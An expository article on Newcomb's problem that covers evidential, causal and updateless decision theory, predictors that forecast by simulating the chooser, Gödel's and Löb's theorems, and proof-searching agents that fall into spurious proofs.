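# Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor, and how a predictor with weaker axioms can still predict correctly

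## Newcomb's problem and the two ways a reasoner can be stronger

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. A predictor forecasts what the agent will do and sets the payoffs based on that forecast before the agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Decision theorists have disagreed about it ever since.

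How the predictor gets its forecast right usually does not matter, but it does when the agent and the predictor are both computer programs. The predictor may forecast by running a copy of the agent, or the agent may have enough computing power to work out the forecast before it chooses. That extra power seems to make the agent lose the prize, even though it sounds like an advantage. Whether it does depends on what one program can prove about another, so the subject requires logic as well as decision theory.

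### The boxes and the two arguments

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). A predictor, which much of the later literature calls Omega, has already predicted the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that the predictor is reliable.

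| | Omega expected one-boxing | Omega expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the puzzle in a letter that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column for *Scientific American*. In that version, the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to base the choice on a random event.

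The case for two-boxing is an argument from dominance. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more either way. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, states the general principle that if you prefer A to B whether or not X holds, and your choice has no causal effect on X, then you should prefer A to B. He also suggests imagining that the opaque box has no back, so that a friend who cannot signal to you can look inside. The friend already sees either a million dollars or an empty box, and nothing you do now will change that.

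The argument for one-boxing is that it has the higher expected payoff when each payoff is weighted by its probability given the choice. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) calculates the expected payoffs for a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, and one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

The predictor does not have to be anywhere near that good. Let p be the probability that it is right, whichever choice the agent makes. Then the two choices have these expected values, in dollars:

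- one-boxing: 1,000,000p
- two-boxing: 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, which means the predictor's accuracy p must be greater than 0.5005, only slightly better than a coin flip.

Many of Gardner's readers found this figure for themselves and saw no further problem. Nozick pointed out that it depends on the value of money being proportional to the amount. If the million is worth only ten times as much to someone as the thousand, the threshold rises to 0.55. The derivation also depends on the predictor being equally accurate about both sorts of agent. Without that assumption, the condition for one-boxing is that the predictor's accuracy on one-boxers and its accuracy on two-boxers add up to more than 1.001. A predictor that always predicts two-boxing is right about every two-boxer and wrong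 about every one-boxer, so its two accuracies add up to 1 and it gives nobody a reason to one-box.

Of the first 148 readers who wrote in to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four thought that such a predictor could not exist, and five proposed some way of cheating. Nozick noted that the one-boxers had raised several different objections to the dominance argument, while hardly any of the two-boxers tried to explain what was wrong with the argument for taking one box.

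### Three decision theories

The disagreement is over which probabilities an agent should use. Evidential decision theory uses conditional probabilities, such as the probability that a box is full given that the agent takes only that box. The calculation above used these probabilities, and it favors one-boxing. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, the evidential agent does whatever it would be glad to hear it had done.

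Causal decision theory counts only what the act can bring about. The choice cannot affect what is already in the box, so the probability q of a full box is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing $1,000,000q + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this method of calculation to a 1972 letter by Robert Stalnaker and a 1978 paper in which Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out. A convinced causal theorist would two-box even if the predictor were infallible, because the one-boxer would still give up an available $1,000.

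Evidential reasoning goes badly wrong in some other cases, which is much of the reason people still hold the causal view. Nozick imagined a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their mid-thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer a university career to professional baseball, but choosing the university would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice is evidence about who his father is but does not affect it. A one-boxer needs to explain why Newcomb's problem is different.

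One-boxers can point out that they end up with more money. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. They can grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time, while holding that the act itself is still a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reject this defense because the predictor awards the million to any agent it foresees one-boxing, regardless of how the agent reaches that choice.

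Yudkowsky had earlier found that the two kinds of case differ in whether an agent has a reason to commit in advance. An agent that could bind itself before Omega's forecast would bind itself to one-box, and a causal theorist would agree, because the commitment causes the box to be full. The gene cases (his own example involves chewing gum and throat abscesses) offer no such incentive, because vowing in advance to play baseball doesn't change whether someone has the gene.

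Updateless decision theory, or UDT, builds something like this advance resolution into the choice itself. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the agent to think of itself as a program that must return an output for a given input. Every program that calls it on that input receives the same output, and so does any program that calls a different but logically equivalent subroutine. The agent then treats the world, including the predictor, as one large program that contains it, and picks the output that gives the best result when the whole program runs. If the forecast depends on what the agent's program returns, returning "one box" causes the opaque box to be filled.

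Updateless decision theory gets its name because the agent chooses without first updating on what it has seen. The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the best agent as the one whose policy, its whole mapping from observations to actions, looks best by its prior beliefs. Dai's example uses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses the agent $100, so causal and evidential agents refuse, though before the toss both would have seen the value of agreeing to pay.

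Dai's theory requires the agent to know what would follow from each output it might return. Dai left this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that he did not specify, which is a large gap in the theory. Proof is an obvious candidate for filling it.

### Proofs, and what a system can establish about itself

A formal system consists of a precise language, axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a machine must be able to tell whether a given list is a proof. Finding a proof may still take great ingenuity.

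Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. Its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every property that its language can express: if zero has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all numbers have it. PA's language can only describe numbers, but we can give every program, every finished run of a program and every proof its own number. "This program halts with output 2" then becomes a statement of arithmetic.

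A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction lets you prove any statement, so an inconsistent system is useless as a guide to what is true. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, which here means true about numbers and programs. Soundness is the stronger property. A sound system must be consistent, because a statement and its negation can't both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

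Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent system containing a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets out the reasoning, which for PA runs as follows. Gödel's method yields a statement G for which PA proves this equivalence: G holds if and only if PA does not prove G. Suppose PA did prove G. Checking a proof is a mechanical computation that PA can reproduce, so PA would also prove that it proves G. By the equivalence, it would then prove that G is false, so PA would be inconsistent. Hence, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.

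PA can express and carry out that whole argument, so it can prove that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G. By the equivalence, "PA does not prove G" amounts to G itself. So if PA could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which is possible only if PA is inconsistent.

The theorem is easier to picture as a fact about a program. Let H be the program that goes through all PA proofs in order and halts only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Then "PA is consistent" is equivalent to "H never halts". If PA is consistent, H runs forever, but PA cannot prove that it does. Adding the axiom "H halts" to PA therefore gives a system that is consistent but not sound. It is consistent because a contradiction in it would give a PA proof that H never halts, but it is unsound because it proves that H halts, which is false.

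ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove about itself. ZFC proves that there is a set of all whole numbers, and uses that set to define what it means for a statement of arithmetic to be true. It then proves that PA's axioms are all true of the set and that the rules of proof never lead from truths to a falsehood. Every line of every PA proof is therefore true, so PA is sound and never proves 0 = 1. ZFC needs the infinite set for this argument, since without its axiom of infinity it is only as strong as PA, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Gödel.

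Only the stronger theory can provide such assurances about the weaker one. If ZFC is consistent, neither ZFC nor PA can prove that it is. As Schwarz points out, anything provable in PA is also provable in ZFC after suitable translation, so a PA proof of ZFC's consistency could be turned into a ZFC proof. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, counts this among the obstacles to trusting a reasoner more powerful than oneself.

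### Every run that ends is a proof

PA is a perfectly good tool for predicting programs that halt, despite its blind spot over H. For example, one simple agent has three instructions: set x to 1; add 1 to x; return x. A() is the agent's output, where 1 means one-boxing and 2 means two-boxing. In the proof below, x₁ and x₂ are the values of x after the first and second instructions, and S(n) is the number after n. The proof uses two of PA's axioms: a + 0 = a and a + S(b) = S(a + b).

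| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ = 1 | first instruction |
| 2 | x₂ = x₁ + 1 | second instruction |
| 3 | x₂ = 1 + 1 | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 1 + 1 = S(1 + 0) | second axiom, since 1 is S(0) |
| 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | first axiom |
| 6 | 1 + 1 = S(1) = 2 | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | x₂ = 2 | lines 3 and 6 |
| 8 | A() = x₂ | third instruction |
| 9 | A() = 2 | lines 7 and 8 |

This agent two-boxes, and PA proves it. Lines 1, 2 and 8 spell out the definition of the program, and the rest is sums.

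The method works for any program that halts. Each step of a computation is an arithmetical fact about how one state of the machine leads to the next, and PA can prove every such fact. Combining these proofs gives a proof of the program's output. Longer runs need longer proofs, but every step is mechanical. Logicians call this property of PA Sigma-1 completeness, though "completeness for halting runs" describes it better. A much weaker system without induction also has it.

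A program that never halts has no finished run to write out, so PA can prove that it runs forever only by a general argument. PA can do this for many programs, such as a plain loop, but not for H.

### More time or more axioms

A reasoner can therefore fall short in two quite separate ways.

A reasoner's computing power is the number of steps it can run, or the length of proof search it can carry out. Suppose an agent runs for a billion steps and then returns 1 or 2. Two reasoners both work in PA, but one can run a million steps and the other ten billion. The second can run the agent to the end and learn its choice. The first may have to guess, even though a proof of the right answer exists in PA. It needs more time, and the axioms of set theory would not be a reliable substitute. Stronger axioms sometimes allow a much shorter proof, but they do not provide a shortcut for long computations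 in general.

Axiom strength is how much a system can prove given unlimited time, and H is the natural example. A reasoner confined to PA can watch H for a trillion steps and learn only that H has not halted yet. However long it searches, it will never find a proof that H runs forever. A reasoner with ZFC has such a proof, of fixed length, and does not need to run H.

However, ZFC has no advantage over PA in proving the output of a program that halts, except perhaps a shorter proof. PA proves the correct output, and ZFC proves everything PA proves, so ZFC could prove a different output only if it were inconsistent.

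One reasoner can have more computing power while another has stronger axioms. For example, one might have PA and a year of computing time, and the other ZFC and one second. The PA reasoner can find out what the billion-step agent does, while the ZFC reasoner may run out of time, but only the ZFC reasoner can ever prove that H does not halt. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor are both reasoners, each trying to work out what the other will do. When the agent can outcompute its predictor, the resulting trouble comes from a difference in computing power, which does not determine which of them has the stronger axioms.

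## Predicting by running a copy of the agent, from 2006

A predictor with enough computing power can predict what a program will do by running it on the same input. If the program one-boxes, the predictor puts the money in the opaque box, and if it two-boxes, the predictor leaves the box empty. The predictor needs a faster computer than the original program has, but it doesn't need to understand how the program works.

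The predictor's copy of the agent goes through the same deliberation as the original, in front of what seem to be the same two boxes. An agent that knows how the predictor works therefore has to consider that it may be the copy. If it is, its choice causes the opaque box to be full or empty, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to one-box. Most of the early literature on Newcomb's problem missed this consequence of predicting by simulation.

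### Why a reliable predictor might need a copy

Copying a program is easy, but the usual chooser in Newcomb's problem is a person. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a blog post from November 2005, argued that no method easier than running a copy would be enough to predict a person. He imagined a chooser whose mind wanders to a childhood summer camp, a counselor called Andrew and some hidden candy bars. The chooser counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that knew nothing about the camp would have had to guess. Since a chooser could base the decision on any memory or mood, a predictor that never fails must be able to forecast all of them. Aaronson called the task "you-complete", after the computer science term for a problem that is complete for a class, meaning that a method for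 solving it would also solve everything else in the class.

He then defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior. By that definition, the predictor's model of you is another you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. You can't tell which one you are by pinching yourself, because the copy pinches itself too. He concluded that you should one-box, and that you can do so while still believing the future doesn't affect the past.

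The statistician Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, came to the same conclusion by asking how the predictor predicts correctly. He would have found the case for two-boxing convincing if philosophers had not skipped that question. People predict each other successfully every day, but some decisions draw on almost everything in a person's head. Neal thought the only plausible way to get those right nearly every time was to measure the person's brain in great detail and simulate the thoughts that follow. He thought anyone who doubted this should at least suggest another mechanism besides time travel, since Nozick had excluded backward causation.

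Neal assumed a functionalist view of the mind, on which having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. On this view the simulation is conscious, and you cannot know that you are not the simulation. This also weakens the argument from the friend who can see into the opaque box. If you are the copy, the friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, he will advise you to take one box.

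The idea is older than either publication. Neal wrote a paper on it in 2006, which the journal *Mind* rejected. In 1979, David Lewis suggested that a good way to predict his choice would be to make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament and see what it chose. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) finds it strange that Lewis and others described such a predictor without noticing that the chooser might be the replica.

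In the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, Omega scans the agent, runs a copy of it in a staged version of the problem, and watches what the copy does. Omega then fills the real boxes and presents them to the original agent. Every influence runs forward in time. The copy's choice affects what goes into the opaque box, and the original's choice affects only which boxes it takes.

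### The causal calculation

Suppose the agent cares only about how much money the original ends up with, whether the agent is the original or the copy. There are four possible situations.

| Situation | Original's payoff if agent one-boxes | Original's payoff if agent two-boxes | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is the original, box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| Agent is the original, box is empty | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
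| Agent is the copy, original will one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | +$1,000,000 |
| Agent is the copy, original will two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is much worse whenever the agent is the copy. Let q be the agent's credence that it is the copy. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 with probability q and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − q, so it is better when

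q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,

which simplifies to q > 1/1001. An agent that thinks there is even a 1% chance that it is the copy should one-box on purely causal grounds.

If there is one copy and one original, and the agent can't tell which it is, its natural credence in being the copy is 1/2. The expected gain from one-boxing is then $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. Neal explains that this is half of the $999,000 difference between a successful one-boxer and a two-boxer because two agents face the decision, and each contributes half of the gain in expectation.

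The predictor's accuracy does not appear in the calculation. A causal agent holds the other agent's choice fixed, and the last column of the table is the same whatever that choice is. The calculation doesn't require the two decisions to be linked, either. One reply under the forum post recommends treating the original and the copy as two different people who will probably choose alike. Someone can reason causally while unsure whether they are a famous person's grandchild or great-grandchild, and being unsure whether they are the copy is no different in principle.

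Evidential decision theory also recommends one-boxing here, so a predictor that works by simulation does not help decide which of the two theories is right.

### Whether the copy cares about the original

The copy will probably cease to exist once it has chosen, and it never gets any money. If it cares only about its own fate, its choice makes no difference to it, so it should choose as if it were the original. Causal decision theory then again recommends taking two boxes. The forum post names this as a possible failure point.

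In *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, Aaronson acknowledged in reply to a reader's question that he had assumed the copy would still aim for the original's payoff. On this assumption, learning that you might be a simulation changes how you should act but not what you are trying to achieve. The same lecture included a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga that depends on the opposite assumption. In the lecture's telling, Dr. Evil is about to launch an attack from a moon base when he learns that Austin Powers has made a perfect replica of him. In Elga's original version, the replica's makers threaten to punish it unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't be sure he is not the replica, so the threat gives him a reason to surrender, but only if the replica cares about what happens to itself. Aaronson saw that he could not accept both solutions without finding a difference between the cases.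 He tentatively suggested that Newcomb's problem specifies no reward for the copy, so the original's payoff is the only one to aim for.

Neal's stronger reply is that the copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the original's, and the copy is never sure that it isn't the original. He also doubts that a purely selfish copy is coherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in that narrow sense would have no reason to care about their own future self either. This argument is somewhat hasty, because a person's future self is a continuation of that person, while the original is not a continuation of the copy.

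The argument works even if the copy cares only slightly about the original. Suppose the copy values each dollar the original receives at a fraction w of what the original would, and let q be the probability that the chooser is the copy. One-boxing is then better when q × w × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × 1,000. If q is 1/2, any w above 1/1000 is enough, so the objection works only if the copy is almost completely indifferent to what the original receives. The 2006 paper also offers a way to avoid the issue by supposing that the chooser always meant to give the money to charity. The original and the copy then want the same outcome, and neither has to care about the other.

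### Whether the copy has a point of view

You can wonder whether you are the copy only if the copy has experiences. Someone who rejects functionalism may say that the simulation has none, which would make it what philosophers call a zombie. In that case, your having experiences tells you that you are the original, so q is zero. Neal accepts that this would follow, and would then treat the simulation like any other forecasting method and take both boxes.

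A chooser who reasons this way will not get the million. The zombie goes through the same steps, reports that it is certainly conscious, and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. That doesn't refute the reasoning, since causal theorists already accept that two-boxers tend to end up poorer. But it means that the case for one-boxing depends, oddly, on a view about consciousness.

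Neal notes that a predictor could easily duplicate an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer and run the copy in the same artificial surroundings on a faster machine, which would give a perfect forecast. He sets this case aside because it is not the standard problem and may not have the same answer. For instance, two computers running the same program on identical inputs may amount to one conscious being rather than two, in which case it makes no sense to ask which of them you are.

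### Treating a weak predictor as a part-time simulator

The least secure premise is that reliable prediction requires simulation. Under the 2005 post, a commenter, Wolfgang, pointed out that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that he was defining a complete emulation as anything that could predict your behavior, and that you could base the choice on any part of your mind. Another commenter doubted that people could do this, since they have limited computing power. The camp example shows that a predictor able to handle every conceivable chooser would need a very full model of each, but not that it needs one of the actual chooser, who probably isn't deciding by counting letters.

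Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far the argument extends to cases without literal simulations. In the title, the *ex ante* optimal policy is the one an agent would choose before facing the problem, and anthropics is reasoning about which observer one might be. Cooper et al. suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, including a prediction in Omega's mind.

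One of its examples is a predictor that is right 75% of the time. Omega could achieve this by flipping a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random, and is right half the time. On tails it simulates the agent and is always right. Before the flip, the expected value of one-boxing is $750,000, and that of two-boxing is $250,000 + $1,000 = $251,000.

The agent then has to decide how likely it is to be the copy, which exists only if the coin landed tails. This is the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin decides whether someone wakes once or twice without remembering the other waking. Philosophers disagree about the answer:

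- "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it between original and copy, so q = 1/4. One-boxing then gains 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250.
- "Thirders" count the agents one would expect to find in each position. The original after heads, the original after tails and the copy after tails get equal shares, so q = 1/3. One-boxing then gains about $332,667.

Both answers are far above 1/1001, so the dispute makes no difference here. The dispute does matter for a predictor that is barely better than chance. Let s be the probability that Omega runs the simulation instead of filling the box at random. Omega is then right with probability (1 + s)/2. Judged in advance, one-boxing is better when s × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000, that is, when s is greater than 1/1000. Omega's accuracy is then above 0.5005, the same threshold as in the ordinary evidential calculation.

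A thirder's credence of being the copy is s/(1 + s), which is greater than 1/1001 exactly when s is greater than 1/1000. A halfer's credence is s/2, which is greater than 1/1001 only when s is greater than 2/1001, nearly twice the thirder's threshold. A causal agent who is a thirder therefore follows the policy that was better in advance for every value of s, but a halfer takes both boxes when s is between the two thresholds, where one-boxing was the better policy.

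### What the 2024 paper proves

Cooper and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that may randomize. A policy is now a set of probabilities for the agent's actions, and the predictor's behavior is a function of that policy. Suppose the predictor runs the agent a fixed number of times, records one action from each run, and applies a rule to the results. It can produce the given behavior this way exactly when the function is a polynomial in the action probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients.

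Omega can't implement every function of p, the agent's probability of one-boxing, by running simulations. Suppose Omega is meant to fill the box with probability 4p(1 − p). The box must be empty if the agent always two-boxes, so Omega has to leave it empty whenever every simulated agent two-boxes. If p = 1/2, the box must be full. But ten simulations of such an agent will all two-box about once in a thousand times, and Omega would then leave the box empty. Adding more simulations makes this error rarer but can't rule it out.

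Where the function does qualify, a causal agent with thirder beliefs can always accept the best policy in advance, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain in departing from it. If the function is merely continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes, and their best policies approach the true best policy. If it is differentiable, the paper defines suitable beliefs directly, with no simulations in the model, and the agent can again accept the best policy.

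The method fails for some predictors whose behavior changes abruptly when the agent's probabilities change slightly. The paper constructs a problem in which no reasonable set of beliefs makes the best policy acceptable to a causal agent. To be reasonable here, an agent must give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, expect its choice to influence that copy's action, and give no credence to situations that never arise. Nozick's rule that the box stays empty if the agent decides at random also produces an abrupt change, and the positive results don't cover a predictor that follows it. Under this rule, an agent that one-boxes with probability 1 finds the box full, but one that does so with probability 0.999 finds it empty.

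They also don't guarantee that the best policy is the only acceptable one. In another example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time, and Dorothea benefits only if Theodora stays silent both times. Dorothea expects Theodora's choices to depend on her own as if Theodora ran three simulations of her each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6. With six simulated copies and one original, Dorothea's credence that she is the original is 1/7. The probabilities of staying silent that she can accept are 0, about 0.36 and about 0.88. Judged in advance, 0.88 is the best of all policies and 0.36 is the worst.

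The same predictor has many simulation models, because one can always add a simulated agent that the predictor ignores. Each model gives the agent a different credence of being simulated. The acceptable policies stay the same, but no fact about the world determines which credence is correct. The paper openly looks for beliefs that would justify good policies. It shows that such beliefs often exist, but this doesn't give an agent an independent reason to hold them.

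### Neal's later analysis

Neal, writing in August 2026, takes the simulations literally, and so gives different advice for different predictors. In 2006 he discussed only a nearly perfect predictor. He now stresses that evidential and causal decision theory already conflict over much less accurate predictors, and that a predictor could be moderately accurate today using ordinary statistics. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in things such as diet, religion and reading. A predictor with access to church membership lists, library records or bowling scores might be right 80% of the time without simulating anyone. In that case he would take both boxes, because there is no simulated copy of the chooser whose decision could affect what is in the opaque box.

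This conflicts with the view that an agent should identify with any prediction that matches its behavior. On that view, an agent facing an 80% predictor could model it as one that simulates the agent 60% of the time and guesses the rest of the time, and would one-box. For Neal, the right choice depends on how the predictor works, not on its accuracy alone. His position fits ordinary causal thinking better, since it doesn't require agents to consider that they might be a bowling score. But agents who two-box on his reasoning will mostly find the opaque box empty.

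He still recommends one-boxing when the predictor does simulate the chooser. He concedes that the simulation may break the rules of the puzzle, because the chooser no longer knows that the boxes have already been filled. If so, he thinks the problem has no legitimate version with a nearly perfect predictor.

He parts company with the earlier view over whether original and copy count as the same person. Aaronson had compared them to water and H₂O. The 2026 paper considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes with the majority. Suppose the original and all three copies one-box with probability p, each randomizing separately. The box is full with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the original's expected payoff is

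1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + 1,000 × (1 − p).

The expected payoff is highest at p ≈ 0.99983, where it is $1,000,000.08. The gain of eight cents is possible because the majority outvotes a single copy that two-boxes, while an original that two-boxes usually gets the extra $1,000 on top of the million. A chooser that doesn't know whether it is the original or a copy would arrive at the same p. It has a 1/4 chance of being the original and a 3/4 chance of being a copy whose vote may be decisive, which makes it indifferent between the two actions at exactly that value.

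Neal takes this to refute the idea that the original and the copies are one person who must always choose alike. It does show that their actions need not match, but all four still use the same p, and he first finds the best p by working out what a single shared value would earn. Someone who treats the agent as choosing one policy for every place it runs would arrive at the same eight cents.

### A predictor that never runs the agent

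Wolfgang made another objection to the 2005 post, half as a joke. If the argument for one-boxing became famous, a predictor could check whether a person knew and accepted it instead of simulating them.

A predictor can sometimes prove what a program returns without running it. Suppose a program A() counts to a trillion and then returns 1. A predictor limited to a million steps can't run A() to the end, but it can read the code. Peano arithmetic has a short proof that the loop finishes, and the next instruction returns 1, so the predictor can prove that A() = 1 in a few lines.

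An agent facing such a predictor has no reason to think it might be a simulation, so its q is zero and the causal calculation again recommends taking two boxes. Yet the forecast depends on the program's output as strictly as if Omega had run a copy. As Cooper and colleagues note, an agent in the simulation argument can influence either its own action or the prediction, depending on which agent it is, but never both. Theories such as Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory treat the choice as settling both the action and the prediction, and so does updateless decision theory, whether or not anyone has run the program beforehand.

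## 2010 to 2011: programs that prove what each choice pays

Updateless decision theory requires an agent to work out what each of its possible outputs leads to, but Dai had not specified how. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, who discussed the theory on LessWrong and an associated mailing list, proposed that the agent search for proofs of these consequences. Such an agent can one-box without considering whether it is a copy, because it can prove that a predictor running its program gets the same answer it does.

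### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote Newcomb's problem as a program that contains both predictor and agent and returns the agent's payoff. The version in his later post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), is equivalent:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
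```

Here box1 is the transparent box and box2 is the opaque one. The program calls A() twice. The first call is Omega's prediction, which determines whether the opaque box is filled, and the second is the agent's actual choice.

To find out what one-boxing pays, assume that A() = 1 and work through the program. Then do the same for A() = 2.

| Line of the program | Assuming A() = 1 | Assuming A() = 2 |
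|---|---|---|
| box1 | box1 = 1,000 | box1 = 1,000 |
| box2 | box2 = 1,000,000 | box2 = 0 |
| return | U() = box2 = 1,000,000 | U() = box1 + box2 = 1,000 |
| Conclusion | A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000 | A()=2 implies U()=1,000 |

Both conclusions have short proofs in PA. The proofs don't use any details of A()'s code, so the conclusions hold for any agent that returns 1 or 2, and you can prove them without knowing which it returns.

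A() is a deterministic program with no input, so its two calls always return the same number, and the payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0 can't occur. The dominance argument for two-boxing doesn't work here because it keeps the contents of the box fixed and varies the choice, which would mean changing the result of the second call without changing the first.

The world program does not have to mention A() by name. Omega might run a rewritten copy of the agent, B(), or use some other method of prediction. If PA can prove that B() = A(), it can prove the same two conclusions with a few extra lines. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider this a major advantage of using proofs, since nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are.

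### The proof-searching agent

Slepnev's 2010 agent has access to its own source code and the world program's. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length and collects every theorem of the form "A()=a implies U()=u". Then it returns the action a with the largest payoff u. In Newcomb's problem, it finds the two theorems above and returns 1.

This is a strange way to decide, because the agent always returns 1. "A()=2" is therefore false, and the agent has worked out the consequences of a statement that contradicts its own source code. Slepnev's title refers to this puzzle of how a deterministic program "could" have acted otherwise. His answer is that the agent considers each action by proving what would follow from it. Only the theorem about the best action needs a true premise, and the agent makes that premise true by taking that action.

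A reader's comment under the post explains why the agent doesn't also prove something that spoils the result. Suppose the agent could prove both that two-boxing pays $5 and that it pays $1,000. Together, the two theorems show that A()=2 leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could also prove that two-boxing pays a billion dollars. It would then two-box and receive $1,000, so PA would have proved a falsehood, which it can't do if it is sound. The argument requires a maximum proof length large enough for the agent to find the billion-dollar proof.

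The agent can't use this argument to predict itself. The argument relies on PA being trustworthy, and PA can't prove even its own consistency.

Slepnev disliked the maximum length, which he called a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines it. Without a limit, the agent needs another rule for when to stop. If it stops as soon as it has found one payoff for each action, the first payoff it finds for an action may be wrong.

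### Spurious proofs

In formal logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If the agent two-boxes, "A()=1" is false, so "A()=1 implies U()=0" and "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000,000" are both true.

An agent that stops early could therefore find the theorems "A()=1 implies U()=0" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" and two-box because of them. Two-boxing makes both of them true. The proof of the first is spurious. It validly shows that one-boxing pays badly, but it works only because the agent doesn't one-box.

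A proof like this can turn up even if the agent hasn't already settled on two boxes for some other reason. This follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA proves P.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", and add "P is false" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA does not prove P. It is inconsistent only if PA proves P, so it has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent, so PA does prove P.

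*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how this can trap an agent that knows the order of its own search. The agent has a provability oracle, an imagined device that determines in one step whether PA proves a given statement. For each action, the agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves will follow from the action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

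His result covers Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent asks about $0 first for one-boxing and about $1,000 first for two-boxing. The following argument can be carried out in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves that A() is not 1.
2. PA then proves "A()=1 implies U()=0", so the agent records $0 for one-boxing.
3. PA proves "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" from the world program, so the agent records $1,000 for two-boxing.
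4. The agent therefore two-boxes, and A() is not 1.

So PA proves "if PA proves that A() is not 1, then A() is not 1". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that A() is not 1. The agent records $0 for one-boxing, takes both boxes and gets $1,000, even though everything it proved was true.

The same mistake can occur in a simpler choice, between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 is worth more, and otherwise takes the $10. If it searches long enough, it always takes the $5. Searching longer doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent's reasoning contains no error.

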